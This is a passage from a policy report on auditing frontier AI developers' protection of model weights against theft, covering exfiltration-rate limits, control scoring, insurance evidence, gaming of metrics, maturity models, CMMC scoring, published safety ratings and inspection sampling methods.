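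Nobody has established how much time is enough. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft leaves the threshold open, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats ten hours as clearly insufficient, but this excludes very few possible thresholds.

A regulator can use detection time to choose a limit on the outgoing rate. The amount a thief gets is the outgoing rate multiplied by the time staff take to notice and stop the transfer. At 1 megabit a second, a thief would get about 2% of the full file during a two-day response, or 22% if the file had been reduced tenfold. RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be much use to anyone, but warns that a quarter of a model built from specialised parts might be dangerous. To keep the loss below 1% of the reduced file with a two-day response, the regulator would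 need a limit of about 46 kilobits a second.

At that rate, an undetected thief would have the whole reduced file after 200 days. Advanced intruders often stay hidden longer than that, so the auditor should report both the time needed to copy the whole file and the amount lost before a typical response.

### Why 98% of controls can mean a coin toss

RAND's 2026 control set for SL3 contains 262 controls against 31 attack routes. A developer that met 257 of the controls could report a score of 98%, whether the five missing ones were minor paperwork or included the limit on who can copy the weights.

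Suppose the score meant something much stronger, namely that the developer had blocked each of the 31 routes with a probability of 0.98. If the routes fail independently, the chance that all of them are blocked is 0.98³¹, or 53%, which leaves about a 47% chance that at least one is open. Raising each probability to 0.99 still leaves a 27% chance. To reduce that to 5%, the developer would have to block every route with a probability of more than 0.998.

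The calculation shows why a high average gives little assurance when the attacker can choose which route to try, although an attacker with an open route must still complete the theft.

It is convenient to assume that safeguards fail independently, but this is probably false because many depend on the same login system, cloud supplier or overworked team. In every row of the table, each route has a 2% chance of being open, and only the relationship between failures changes. In the middle row, a shared cause has a 1% chance of opening every route at once, and the rest of the risk is independent.

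| How failures are related | At least one of 31 routes is open | Two particular safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47% | 0.04% |
| Partly from a shared cause | 28% | 1% |
| Entirely from a shared cause | 2% | 2% |

Shared causes lower the chance of at least one open route but make it much more likely that layers of defence fail together. If one failure opens everything, fewer companies have an opening at any given time, but those that do have no defence left. A developer that relies on two layers of defence could be 50 times more exposed than it thinks. If instead failures never coincided, for instance because fixing one weakness kept creating another elsewhere, the chance of at least one open route would rise to 62%.

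An auditor can't tell from a list of controls how much they depend on one another. RAND requires independent layers of security, two at SL3 and four at SL4, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It is therefore useful to count how many layers a single stolen administrator account would defeat.

### Do any of these numbers predict breaches?

Insurance firms are well placed to find out which numbers carry information about security, because they can learn both what controls a client has and whether the client later makes a claim. The best-known studies come from Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy. It sells advice on cyber risk, so it has an interest in finding that its questionnaires predict claims.

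Marsh McLennan (2023) compared 12 security controls. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to servers and other components, a practice called hardening, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies requiring a second proof of identity at login were just 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage, and that the method worked only where companies applied it to every access point for critical and sensitive data.

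That last result is a good reason not to count a control as simply present or absent. A developer that protects 95% of its administrator logins might score well even though a thief would use the other 5%.

Hardening, which ranked first by a clear margin two years earlier, was no longer among the top four controls in the firm's 2025 report. That report drew on clients' self-assessments and insurance claims, and found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident, according to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). This put response planning fourth. TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025) lists the top three as software that watches individual devices for attacks, logging and monitoring, and staff training with phishing tests.

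The change may reflect different clients, different questions or real changes in how criminals work. Whatever the cause, it makes any one ranking hard to trust. It is also hard to separate the effect of a control in these studies from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it. A firm that rehearses breaches probably does many other things well, so regulators who forced a careless firm to rehearse might not see 13% fewer incidents.

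Marsh McLennan also compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, using data from Bitsight, a company that measures security from outside. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that 14 of the company's measures had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. Bitsight has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the measures. A statistically significant correlation across thousands of firms can also be too weak to predict much about any one of them.

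Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the answer but often have worse data. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) used information about individual firms to predict whether they would have incidents and how many. Most firms had none, which left little variation for estimating the number. The study could not include the size of losses because too little of that data is public. Once the researchers accounted for a firm's characteristics, an incident of one type did not help predict incidents of another, though those characteristics could still be shared causes that raise several risks at once.

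None of this evidence concerns the theft of model weights by a state. Insurance claims come from incidents that a company noticed and that cost it money, but a spy may copy a file without being noticed or costing the company anything. There are also far too few frontier developers to repeat the studies on them. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a frequency of about 0.015 for data breaches at information firms, based on a data set of 12,000 incidents. If that is a yearly rate, ten developers would together have about one breach every seven years. Frontier developers surely attract more attackers than the average firm, but even at ten times the rate, it would take decades to show that one metric predicts breaches better than another.

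The insurers' results are still relevant to the threat from ordinary criminals, who use many of the same methods against every kind of company. The results support checking for secure settings, complete coverage and good monitoring, but they don't justify converting a developer's score into a probability that its weights are safe.

### The case against quantifying security

Some researchers doubt that such a probability could ever be meaningful. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that a successful attack proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure without a particular safeguard. If the system survives ten years without it, the claim's defenders can say that the right attacker hasn't come along yet.

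Herley worried that organisations accumulate security requirements without knowing which are worth the effort, because new attacks keep adding safeguards to the list and no evidence can justify removing one. For example, a year without an alarm from RAND's fake weights could mean that the trap is useless or that there were no intruders, so it gives nobody a reason to drop the measure.

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) reviewed research from 1981 to 2008 and concluded that the validity of most methods for quantifying security was unclear, because researchers had rarely tested them against real data. Many had also borrowed assumptions from other fields without showing that they held for security. The 47% above is open to this criticism because it relies on multiplying failure probabilities, as engineers do for machine parts that wear out on their own, while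 an attacker deliberately looks for parts that are already weak.

In NIST's guide, Schroeder and colleagues call perfect measurement "challenging" because mathematical models differ from the systems people build. They recommend trying relative measures and tracking them over time. A developer that cuts the number of people who can copy its weights from 200 to 20 has improved its security, even if nobody can say how much the probability of theft has fallen.

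Herley's argument that nobody can confirm a system is secure also has less force against narrow claims. If the claim is that no more than 1 megabit a second leaves a building, one reading of 2 megabits a second would refute it. Such limits matter for security because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Somebody still has to find every channel, and a search that finds no others doesn't prove there are none, but the remaining disagreement is about cables and doors, which people can inspect.

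Claims about whether a safeguard is worth having can also be tested, if they concern rates across many organisations. If companies without a safeguard had no more breaches than similar companies with it, that would be evidence against requiring it. The insurers' studies attempt this comparison, though imperfectly. The sceptics are largely right about state espionage, for which there is no comparable record. Any percentage given for the chance of resisting a state is still a judgement, and the auditor should label it as one. Measurements of bandwidth, access and delay can inform that judgement but cannot replace it.

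### Gaming, and numbers that resist it

Once a number affects a company's licence or reputation, staff have a reason to improve it in the easiest way, which only sometimes makes the weights safer. For example, Schroeder and colleagues describe how a badly designed phishing test can produce a better success rate while revealing less about whether staff would recognise a convincing message. A security team under pressure may prefer the easier test without anyone lying about the results.

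Companies can also deliberately overstate their security to get an insurance discount. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* models this as a game in which the insurer decides when an audit is worth its cost. An insurer can wait for a claim and then check whether the client told the truth. Waiting works less well for a regulator of model weights, because a theft might never be discovered, and an audit afterward could not get the weights back.

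The weight-specific measures all have cheap ways to improve them, most of which a tighter definition would close off.

| Number | How to improve it without improving security | A definition that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Copying time | Store each weight at 16 bits instead of 8, which doubles the file and the time | The regulator fixes the bits per weight |
| People able to read the weights | Replace named users with one shared service account | Count everybody who can use or change the service |
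| Stored copies | Call a compressed or slightly retrained version a different model | Count every file from which a thief could rebuild a similar model |
| Share of accesses with two approvals | Have a colleague approve every request automatically | Also report how often and how quickly the second person decides, and how many requests they refuse |
| Time to detect a test transfer | Warn the security team in advance | The auditor chooses the date, speed and route |

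Some numbers are misleading on their own. A monitoring system that raises an alarm about everything will catch every test transfer, but staff will soon learn to ignore it, so detection time should be reported with the number of false alarms. A developer can reduce the number of people with access by giving a few administrators very broad permissions, so the auditor should also check what each remaining account can do.

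Who produces the data also matters. Schroeder and colleagues recommend having someone outside the unit that owns the information collect the measurements where possible. An auditor can go further and recalculate the figure from the original logs. This protects against an overly favorable summary but not against edited logs, so RAND's SL4 list calls for hardware that prevents anyone from changing them. A one-way connection to a separate network would do this, because it lets logs in but prevents anyone on the developer's main network from reaching them afterwards.

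Stable definitions make trends visible, but they also give staff time to learn what the auditor looks for. The regulator can publish the definition and the required result, keep both the same from year to year, and let the auditor change the details of each test. Staff would know, for example, that they had to stop an unusual transfer within two days, but not whether the next test transfer would start in the training cluster, a research server or a backup system.

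## Can maturity levels and ratings rank developers?

Maturity models and ratings can be useful, but none currently shows which developer's weights would be hardest to steal. Other industries use maturity models to combine many measurements into a single level or grade, and several groups already publish ratings of AI companies. A regulator with a dozen measurements for every developer will be tempted to combine them in the same way.

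### What a maturity model grades

A maturity model grades how established and repeatable an organisation's processes are. The best-known one began with software. In the 1980s the US Defense Department often received software late and over budget, and it wanted a way to judge contractors before hiring them. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University responded with the Capability Maturity Model, published in 1991, which has five levels:

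1. Initial: projects succeed mainly through the efforts of talented people.
2. Repeatable: managers can repeat what worked on similar projects.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows a documented process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures the process and its results.
5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

The model grades how a contractor works because the buyer can't inspect a product that doesn't exist yet. An auditor can't observe next year's attacks either, so it makes some sense to ask whether a company does its security work reliably. But good habits and good results don't always go together. The software tester James Bach objected in 1994 that some very successful software companies would get the lowest grade.

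The US Energy Department applied the idea to security in 2012 with the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), at first for electric utilities. The current version has more than 350 practices in ten domains, such as access management, incident response and suppliers. Each domain gets its own level from 0 to 3. At level 1, the organisation carries out the basic practices, perhaps improvising. At level 2, it documents them and provides enough staff and money. At level 3, it also has a policy, names the people responsible and checks whether the practices work. Organisations usually evaluate themselves and choose a target level for each domain. The Energy Department doesn't expect everyone to aim for level 3 in every domain.

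Suppose three developers each have a process for granting access to model weights. At the first, an engineer asks a manager in a chat message. The second has a written procedure and a team to run it. The third has those plus a policy, a named owner and a yearly review. Each process is more mature than the last, but all three could leave hundreds of people able to copy the weights. A start-up that has no written procedure but keeps its only copy on a disconnected computer in a locked room would get a low maturity rating, even though most criminals would find its weights harder to steal.

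RAND's security levels measure resistance to an attacker. If a criminal group stole the weights from a company rated SL3, the theft would be evidence against the rating. A utility at C2M2 level 3 could suffer a similar theft and keep its level, because the level depends on its policies, staff and reviews, which would still be in place.

Maturity still affects how long protection lasts. The start-up's arrangement may not last once the company has twenty employees, and nobody would have written down why the computer was disconnected. An auditor who saw a system withstand an attack in March needs some evidence about the company's processes to judge whether it would withstand another in December.

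### The Defense Department's levels

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The first version, from 2020, had five levels and graded contractors' processes as well as their safeguards. The 2021 revision dropped the process grades and, as MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* recounts, reduced the five levels to three. Despite its name, CMMC now mainly grades how many of the listed safeguards a contractor has in place.

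| Level | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor itself |
| 2 | 110 requirements from the NIST publication SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract |
| 3 | All of Level 2, plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department's own assessment centre, after a perfect Level 2 result |

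Level 3 comes closest to RAND's approach, since NIST wrote SP 800-172 with advanced, persistent attackers in mind. The regulation, published in the eCFR, requires a security team on watch around the clock, a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, and regular searches for hidden intruders. It also requires a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year. The testers don't have to report any result, so a contractor meets this requirement by conducting the test, even if the testers get in everywhere.

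### Working out a score

eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* starts a Level 2 assessment at 110 points, one for each requirement, and subtracts points for each unmet requirement. An assessment loses 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, 3 points if the effect is specific and confined, and 1 point if it is limited or indirect.

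On the current lists, an unmet requirement loses the contractor 5 points in 42 cases, 3 points in 14 and 1 point in 51. Two more requirements, on multifactor authentication and encryption, lose it 3 or 5 points depending on how much it has done. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because the assessment can't go ahead without it. A contractor that had only the plan would score 110 − (42 × 5) − (14 × 3) − 51 − (2 × 5) = −203.

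A contractor that meets every requirement except multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) loses 5 points and scores 105, or 95% of the maximum. But its staff, including administrators, log in with only a password, so anyone who stole an administrator's password could log in as that administrator.

This contractor's score is well above the minimum for conditional Level 2 status, but the score is not the only condition. A contractor can get conditional status with 88 of the 110 points (80%), and then has 180 days to fix what is missing. Final status requires all 110, according to the cloud vendor Knox Systems. Under the rule on conditional status, which CustomsMobile reproduces, no unmet requirement may be worth more than 1 point, except where the contractor encrypts its data with a product that lacks federal validation. The contractor must also meet a few named requirements,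 including the security plan, regardless of their point value.

| What the contractor lacks | Score | Conditional Level 2 status |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication for everyone | 105 | No |
| Multifactor authentication for ordinary users working on site | 107 | No |
| Federal validation of the encryption it uses | 107 | Yes |
| 22 requirements worth 1 point each | 88 | Yes, if none is on the list of exclusions |

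The contractor with 88 points passes and the one with 105 fails, so the score alone isn't enough to tell who qualified. A contractor can also get a perfect score without completing every safeguard, because assessors count a requirement as met if the security plan describes a permanent exception and any measures that compensate for it, or if the contractor is making documented progress on a temporary deficiency.

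The deductions also reflect the information that CMMC protects. A contractor loses only 1 point for failing to control where sensitive information can flow, and 1 point for failing to divide duties so that one person can't do serious damage alone. It could lack both protections and still score 108. Other requirements provide some of the same protection, and a contractor loses 5 points for failing to monitor the network's outer boundary, for example. But limits on outgoing data and on what one person can do are among the most important protections for model weights, so a regulator who adopted the method would need different deductions.

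### Minimum requirements

Under the rule on open gaps, a contractor can't make up for missing login checks with good training records, as it could if scores were averaged. C2M2 avoids this problem by reporting each domain separately. An organisation at level 3 in nine domains and level 0 in access management would average 2.7, ahead of one at level 2 in all ten, but the separate results make the weakness in access management obvious.

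An auditor could refuse to award any level to an AI developer that can't list every copy of its weights, lets one person copy them unaided, or stores them on laptops. In *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard for RAND's highest level.

Minimum requirements also have drawbacks. The regulator has to decide which gaps are intolerable, and the answer depends on the attacker. Multifactor authentication is a strong defense against a criminal with a stolen password but does almost nothing to stop an engineer with legitimate access. A pass-or-fail rule also treats a company that barely fails like one that has hardly started, and it gives companies no reason to keep improving once they pass. The regulator can address this by using a short list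 of minimums to decide who passes and publishing the other measurements to show progress beyond the minimums.

The list should be short, because each item that everyone must meet raises the cost of entry. Many contracts were due to require a CMMC Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the Defense Department suspended the requirement, saying that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The co-founder of a five-person company told Congress that preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any problems would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

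Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* points out that the underlying duties to protect information remain in force. For now, contractors mostly assess themselves, though the government leads some assessments. Self-assessment has obvious weaknesses. In November 2026, two contractors paid $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate self-assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

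Two of the complaints about CMMC are relevant to AI. Contractors told Congress that the government marks sensitive information inconsistently, so they end up securing whole systems to protect a few documents. A frontier developer has less of this problem, at least with weights, because it knows which files matter most. The other complaint, that CMMC relies too much on assessments of a single moment, is harder to avoid. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, and in that time an AI developer might train several generations of models and move them between many data centres. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to rely less on such assessments. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's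 *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Ratings of what developers publish

No regulator has yet graded AI developers in this way. Most of the public ratings are based on what the companies have written.

The most detailed rating comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then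 two others checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so developers could score much higher without devising new commitments.

Security was only a small part of the total, and the results on the security criteria look very different.

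| What the researchers looked for | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Described security measures | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% | Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| A security target for each level of model capability | G42 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75% | OpenAI 10% |
| A target in measurable terms | Google DeepMind 50% | Ten of the 12 at 0% |
| Proof that the measures reach the target | Amazon 50%, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25% | Eight of the 12 at 10% or less |
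| Outside verification that the measures are sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% | The other ten below that |

Meta scored well for stating how secure its models should be and poorly for describing how it would secure them, while OpenAI's scores were the reverse. Amazon scored highest on security measures but only matched the median overall. A regulator could therefore use the same scores to rank any of several companies first, depending on which criteria it weighted most.

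Even the order of the top two depends on the weighting. Anthropic leads because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Without that area, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. The gap in the full ranking is also small given how coarsely each criterion is scored, in steps of 25 points in the middle of the scale. If all 65 criteria counted equally, OpenAI would move ahead by scoring 25 points higher on three of them.

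A developer can also score highly on security measures by giving details that have little to do with preventing theft. Amazon's policy spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards, though thieves rarely need to break encryption. Google DeepMind got its score for measurable targets largely by citing RAND's security levels, but choosing a level earns credit whether or not the company has reached it. xAI scored 0% because it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". That score is fair for the statement, but xAI's actual defences could be good or bad.

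Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong defences and a thin policy will score too low, and that one that breaks the good promises in its policy will score too high. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although its policy promised to share the results. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

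A company has good reason to keep its network diagrams secret, but it reveals little sensitive information by stating which attackers it plans to stop or whether an outsider has tested its defences.

The main index of AI companies is broader still. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July, grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. None of these is devoted to information security. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but these changes do not show whether either company's weights became harder or easier to steal.

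The indices also rank developers differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating counts. Theirs gives credit for explicit commitments, while others also give credit for safety research and reports on individual models.

### Claims about actual defences

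Much less is public about how well developers' defences work. The most specific claim comes from Anthropic, which says it applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose the attackers and decided for itself that it had met the requirements. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 25% for outside verification because its policy mentioned planned independent audits but did not require them.

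Anthropic and OpenAI also list ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type 2 reports, and in January 2025 Anthropic announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Outside auditors checked these, unlike most of the other claims, but only within the scope each company chose.

Thiergart gave the best-known estimate on RAND's scale in the same May 2025 talk. She thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said this was "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart was in a good position to judge, because her task force included about 40 people from across the industry. But she named no companies and gave no evidence that an outsider could check. She also leads a group that wants developers to reach SL5, which gives her some reason to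 stress how far they have to go.

Her estimate and the Financial Times report of December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, come from different people, who may not have meant the same thing by SL3. Comparing the two therefore doesn't establish that the leading developers had made almost no progress in 18 months.

| Claim | What it rates | What an outsider has verified |
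|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues' scores | Published policies | The wording, which anyone can check; no defences |
| Future of Life Institute's grades | Safety practices in general | No domain devoted to information security |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports | Security management and selected controls | Auditors checked what was in scope, without a named attacker |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement | Defences against attackers that Anthropic chose | No published outside confirmation |
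| Thiergart's estimate, May 2025 | Defences of unnamed developers | No published evidence |
| Financial Times report, December 2026 | Defences of OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessments that remain unpublished, described by two unnamed people |

Outsiders have therefore mostly verified claims about things other than resistance to attack, leaving most claims about resistance unverified. Even a correct RAND level can be misleading if it is used to describe a whole company. Thiergart noted that many people regard Google as a leader in security, yet one of its engineers left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

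### When one developer is clearly ahead

Better evidence would allow some comparisons between developers without a single grade. Suppose that at one developer 20 people can copy the weights and staff stop an unusual transfer within two days, while at another 60 people can copy them and staff take up to five days. If the auditors at both developers used the same definitions and covered every copy of the weights, the first developer does better on both measures, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much importance a regulator gives each one.

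If the second developer stops transfers within an hour, the ranking is no longer obvious, because that developer has more potential insiders but would lose less data to a slow theft over the network. A regulator worried mainly about bribery might prefer the first developer, and one worried mainly about hackers might prefer the second. Publishing both figures, with the date, the systems covered and the name of the assessor, would show both regulators this difference, which a shared grade of "level 3" would hide.

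## How do inspectors check that controls exist and work?

An inspector can read the records about a control, ask staff how they use it, and try to get past it. Each method finds faults that the other two miss. Even together, they cover only the systems inspected and only the days of the inspection, so the inspector also has to decide how much to check and how long to trust the result.

SP 800-53A, NIST's manual for assessing the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue, sets out three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the manual's procedures for government contractors. It defines testing as using a safeguard under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

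### One control, three methods

A rule that two people must approve any reading of the model weights is an example of what SP 800-53 calls dual authorization. The control, reproduced in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, applies to whichever commands and actions the organisation lists. NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2022) gives a procedure for checking a similar requirement. The inspector determines whether the organisation has identified the sensitive operations that need two approvals, and whether it applies the rule to them. NIST replaced this edition in May 2026, so inspectors should check the wording of the new one.

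Before checking anything else, the inspector should write down every way to get a readable copy of the weights and compare this with the developer's list of operations that require two approvals. A developer that lists only "downloading the released model's weights" and always requires two approvals for it would arguably pass, even though a single engineer could read a checkpoint, restore a backup, start a job that loads the weights or change who the approvers are.

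The inspector then examines the records. NIST's suggestions include the policy, the system's settings, the commands that need two approvals and the audit records. Comparing records from separate systems is especially useful. If the storage system logged 2,000 reads of the weights in three months and the approval system logged 1,988 approved requests, at least 12 reads need an explanation. A computer can match every entry in the two logs, so the inspector doesn't need to sample them.

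Inspectors who examine records can miss a read that bypassed the logs, for example when an administrator copied the whole disk. The records can also show two names when one person controls both accounts.

An audit report that says the inspector "examined" a control may describe very different amounts of work. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older edition of the catalogue but still usable as a model, sets out three grades. Applied to the two-person rule, they might look like this:

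| Grade | Reading documents | Watching the control | Choosing what to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Review the policy for required content and obvious errors | Observe one request | A representative sample of requests and machines |
| Focused | Study the policy and settings in more depth | Also investigate how the system handles the request | Also add items that matter most, such as the backup servers |
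| Comprehensive | Analyse whether the documents are correct, complete and consistent | Also analyse the results and follow up with further checks | Extend the sample further |

Interviews can uncover habits that leave no record. NIST suggests talking to administrators, system developers, and the staff responsible for backups and access. The inspector could ask what happens when the second approver is asleep, who can switch the rule off, and when somebody last refused a request. An engineer might explain that the night shift shares a login token. Interviewing people separately helps, because a manager in the room may discourage such answers. But staff can be mistaken, rehearsed or dishonest, and they can't report an account that everybody has forgotten.

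To test the rule, the inspector writes down the expected result and then tries to break it:

- request access with only one approval;
- approve a request from a second account belonging to the same person;
- reuse yesterday's approval to read a different file;
- use the emergency account;
- switch off the approval service in a test environment and see whether the storage stays locked.

Testing is the most direct of the three methods, but it covers only the routes the inspector thinks of. It also can't reveal that two approvers have agreed to steal the weights together, because the system would let them in as designed. SP 800-53 suggests rotating the approvers to reduce that risk.

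Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri use the second label both when there may be a problem and when the inspector couldn't get enough information to decide. An AI auditor should report these two cases separately, because a developer that withholds its logs may have excellent security or none. The auditor should also explain each "satisfied" label, because NIST doesn't expect inspectors to use all three methods every time, and a control could get this label after somebody had only read the policy.

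### How many machines should an inspector check?

Suppose a developer stores weights on 10,000 machines, each of which should refuse a read without two approvals. An inspector can't test them all by hand. If a fraction p of them have a fault, the chance that n randomly chosen machines are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the inspector finds no faults, any value of p that would make this chance less than 5% is implausible. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper limit on the fault rate, with 95% confidence:

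p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Machines checked, no faults found | Fault rate is below | Faulty machines that could remain among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole; otherwise it slightly overstates the limit. It also requires the inspector to count every fault. One fault among 60 machines raises the limit to about 7.7%, and repairing that machine during the inspection doesn't bring the limit back to 4.9%, because any faulty machines outside the sample remain unrepaired.

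A fault rate below 5% might be acceptable for office laptops, but it gives little assurance when an attacker needs only one faulty machine. If exactly one of the 10,000 machines is faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check 9,500 machines.

Unusual machines are also easy to miss. If 100 of the 10,000 are research servers with their own settings, a sample of 60 has about a 55% chance of including none of them. The inspector should therefore sample each type of machine separately.

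The calculation fails if the developer chooses the sample, since it could pick 60 machines it knows to be in order. A developer can also skew the sample by leaving machines off the list. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor gets the full inventory of models and compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems before selecting a sample, which helps reveal omissions. An inspector could check a list of machines in the same way against purchase records and network traffic. The inspector should then finalize the list, select machines at random and visit them before anyone has time to repair them.

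A random sample can easily miss a single bad machine, so the developer needs software that checks every machine. The inspector can use the sample to test that software. If its reports are correct for 60 randomly chosen machines, it is probably wrong about fewer than 5% of all machines. Those could still include a serious error, so it also helps to reduce the number of machines that can reach the weights.

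### When automated checks certify faulty systems

The payment-card industry has relied on automated checks for years. Online shops that take card payments must pass regular scans of their websites, and most small merchants are checked only by these scans and questionnaires they fill in themselves. To test how well the scans work, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a realistic online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those.

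The researchers had six commercial scanners check the shop. They fixed only the flaws each scanner required them to fix, rescanned the shop and counted the flaws left when it passed.

| Scanner | Approved by the industry's council | Price per year | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4, which share a system | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
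| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners passed a shop that still sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. None found either of the two places where an attacker could send commands to the database through a login form. Some scanners also passed the shop despite detecting serious flaws. For example, several detected that anyone on the internet could reach the database, which should have meant automatic failure.

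More expensive scanners weren't reliably better. The most expensive one gave the same results as one costing a sixth as much, because both used the same system. An AI developer that hires two audit firms should therefore ask whether they use the same tools, because if they do, the second audit may add nothing.

Rahaman and colleagues also wrote their own scanner, which ran 17 tests without disrupting the websites it checked. They scanned 1,203 real online shops and found that 94% broke at least one of the card industry's rules and 86% had a violation that should have prevented certification.

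The study covers only scans from outside, and on-site auditors might have found more. But the card industry requires on-site audits only for large merchants. These audits don't guarantee security either. The retailer Target was marked as compliant in 2013, when thieves took the details of 40 million cards.

The results matter for AI because two of the three compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketched for developers would rely on regular vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits. The third, enforced by the government, would add in-person inspections and independent government attempts to break in. Six of the 35 flaws in the test shop concerned how it stored card numbers and passwords, which no scanner could detect from outside. Most of the controls on model weights are also inside the network, so an outside scan would probably reveal even less about an AI developer than about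 a shop.

A regulator could test its auditors with the researchers' method. It could build a small training cluster, introduce faults such as an unlogged backup account, and ask each audit firm to inspect it. The card industry's council already makes scanning companies pass a similar test before it approves them, but the approved scanners still missed a lot. The regulator should therefore repeat the test after approving a firm and change the faults from time to time.

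Self-attestation, in which a developer signs a statement that it meets a requirement, is weaker because nobody else checks the system. Defence contractors still mostly assess themselves under CMMC. Two of them together paid $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate self-assessments, which suggests that legal risk may not be enough to keep such assessments accurate, though it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

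### How long does a finding last?

Even a correct finding can become outdated within days. An engineer may add a storage server, or give a colleague permission to bypass the approval system during an outage and forget to revoke it. In continuous monitoring, software constantly checks for such changes and alerts somebody. NIST restructured the procedures in SP 800-53A partly to support automated tools and continuous monitoring.

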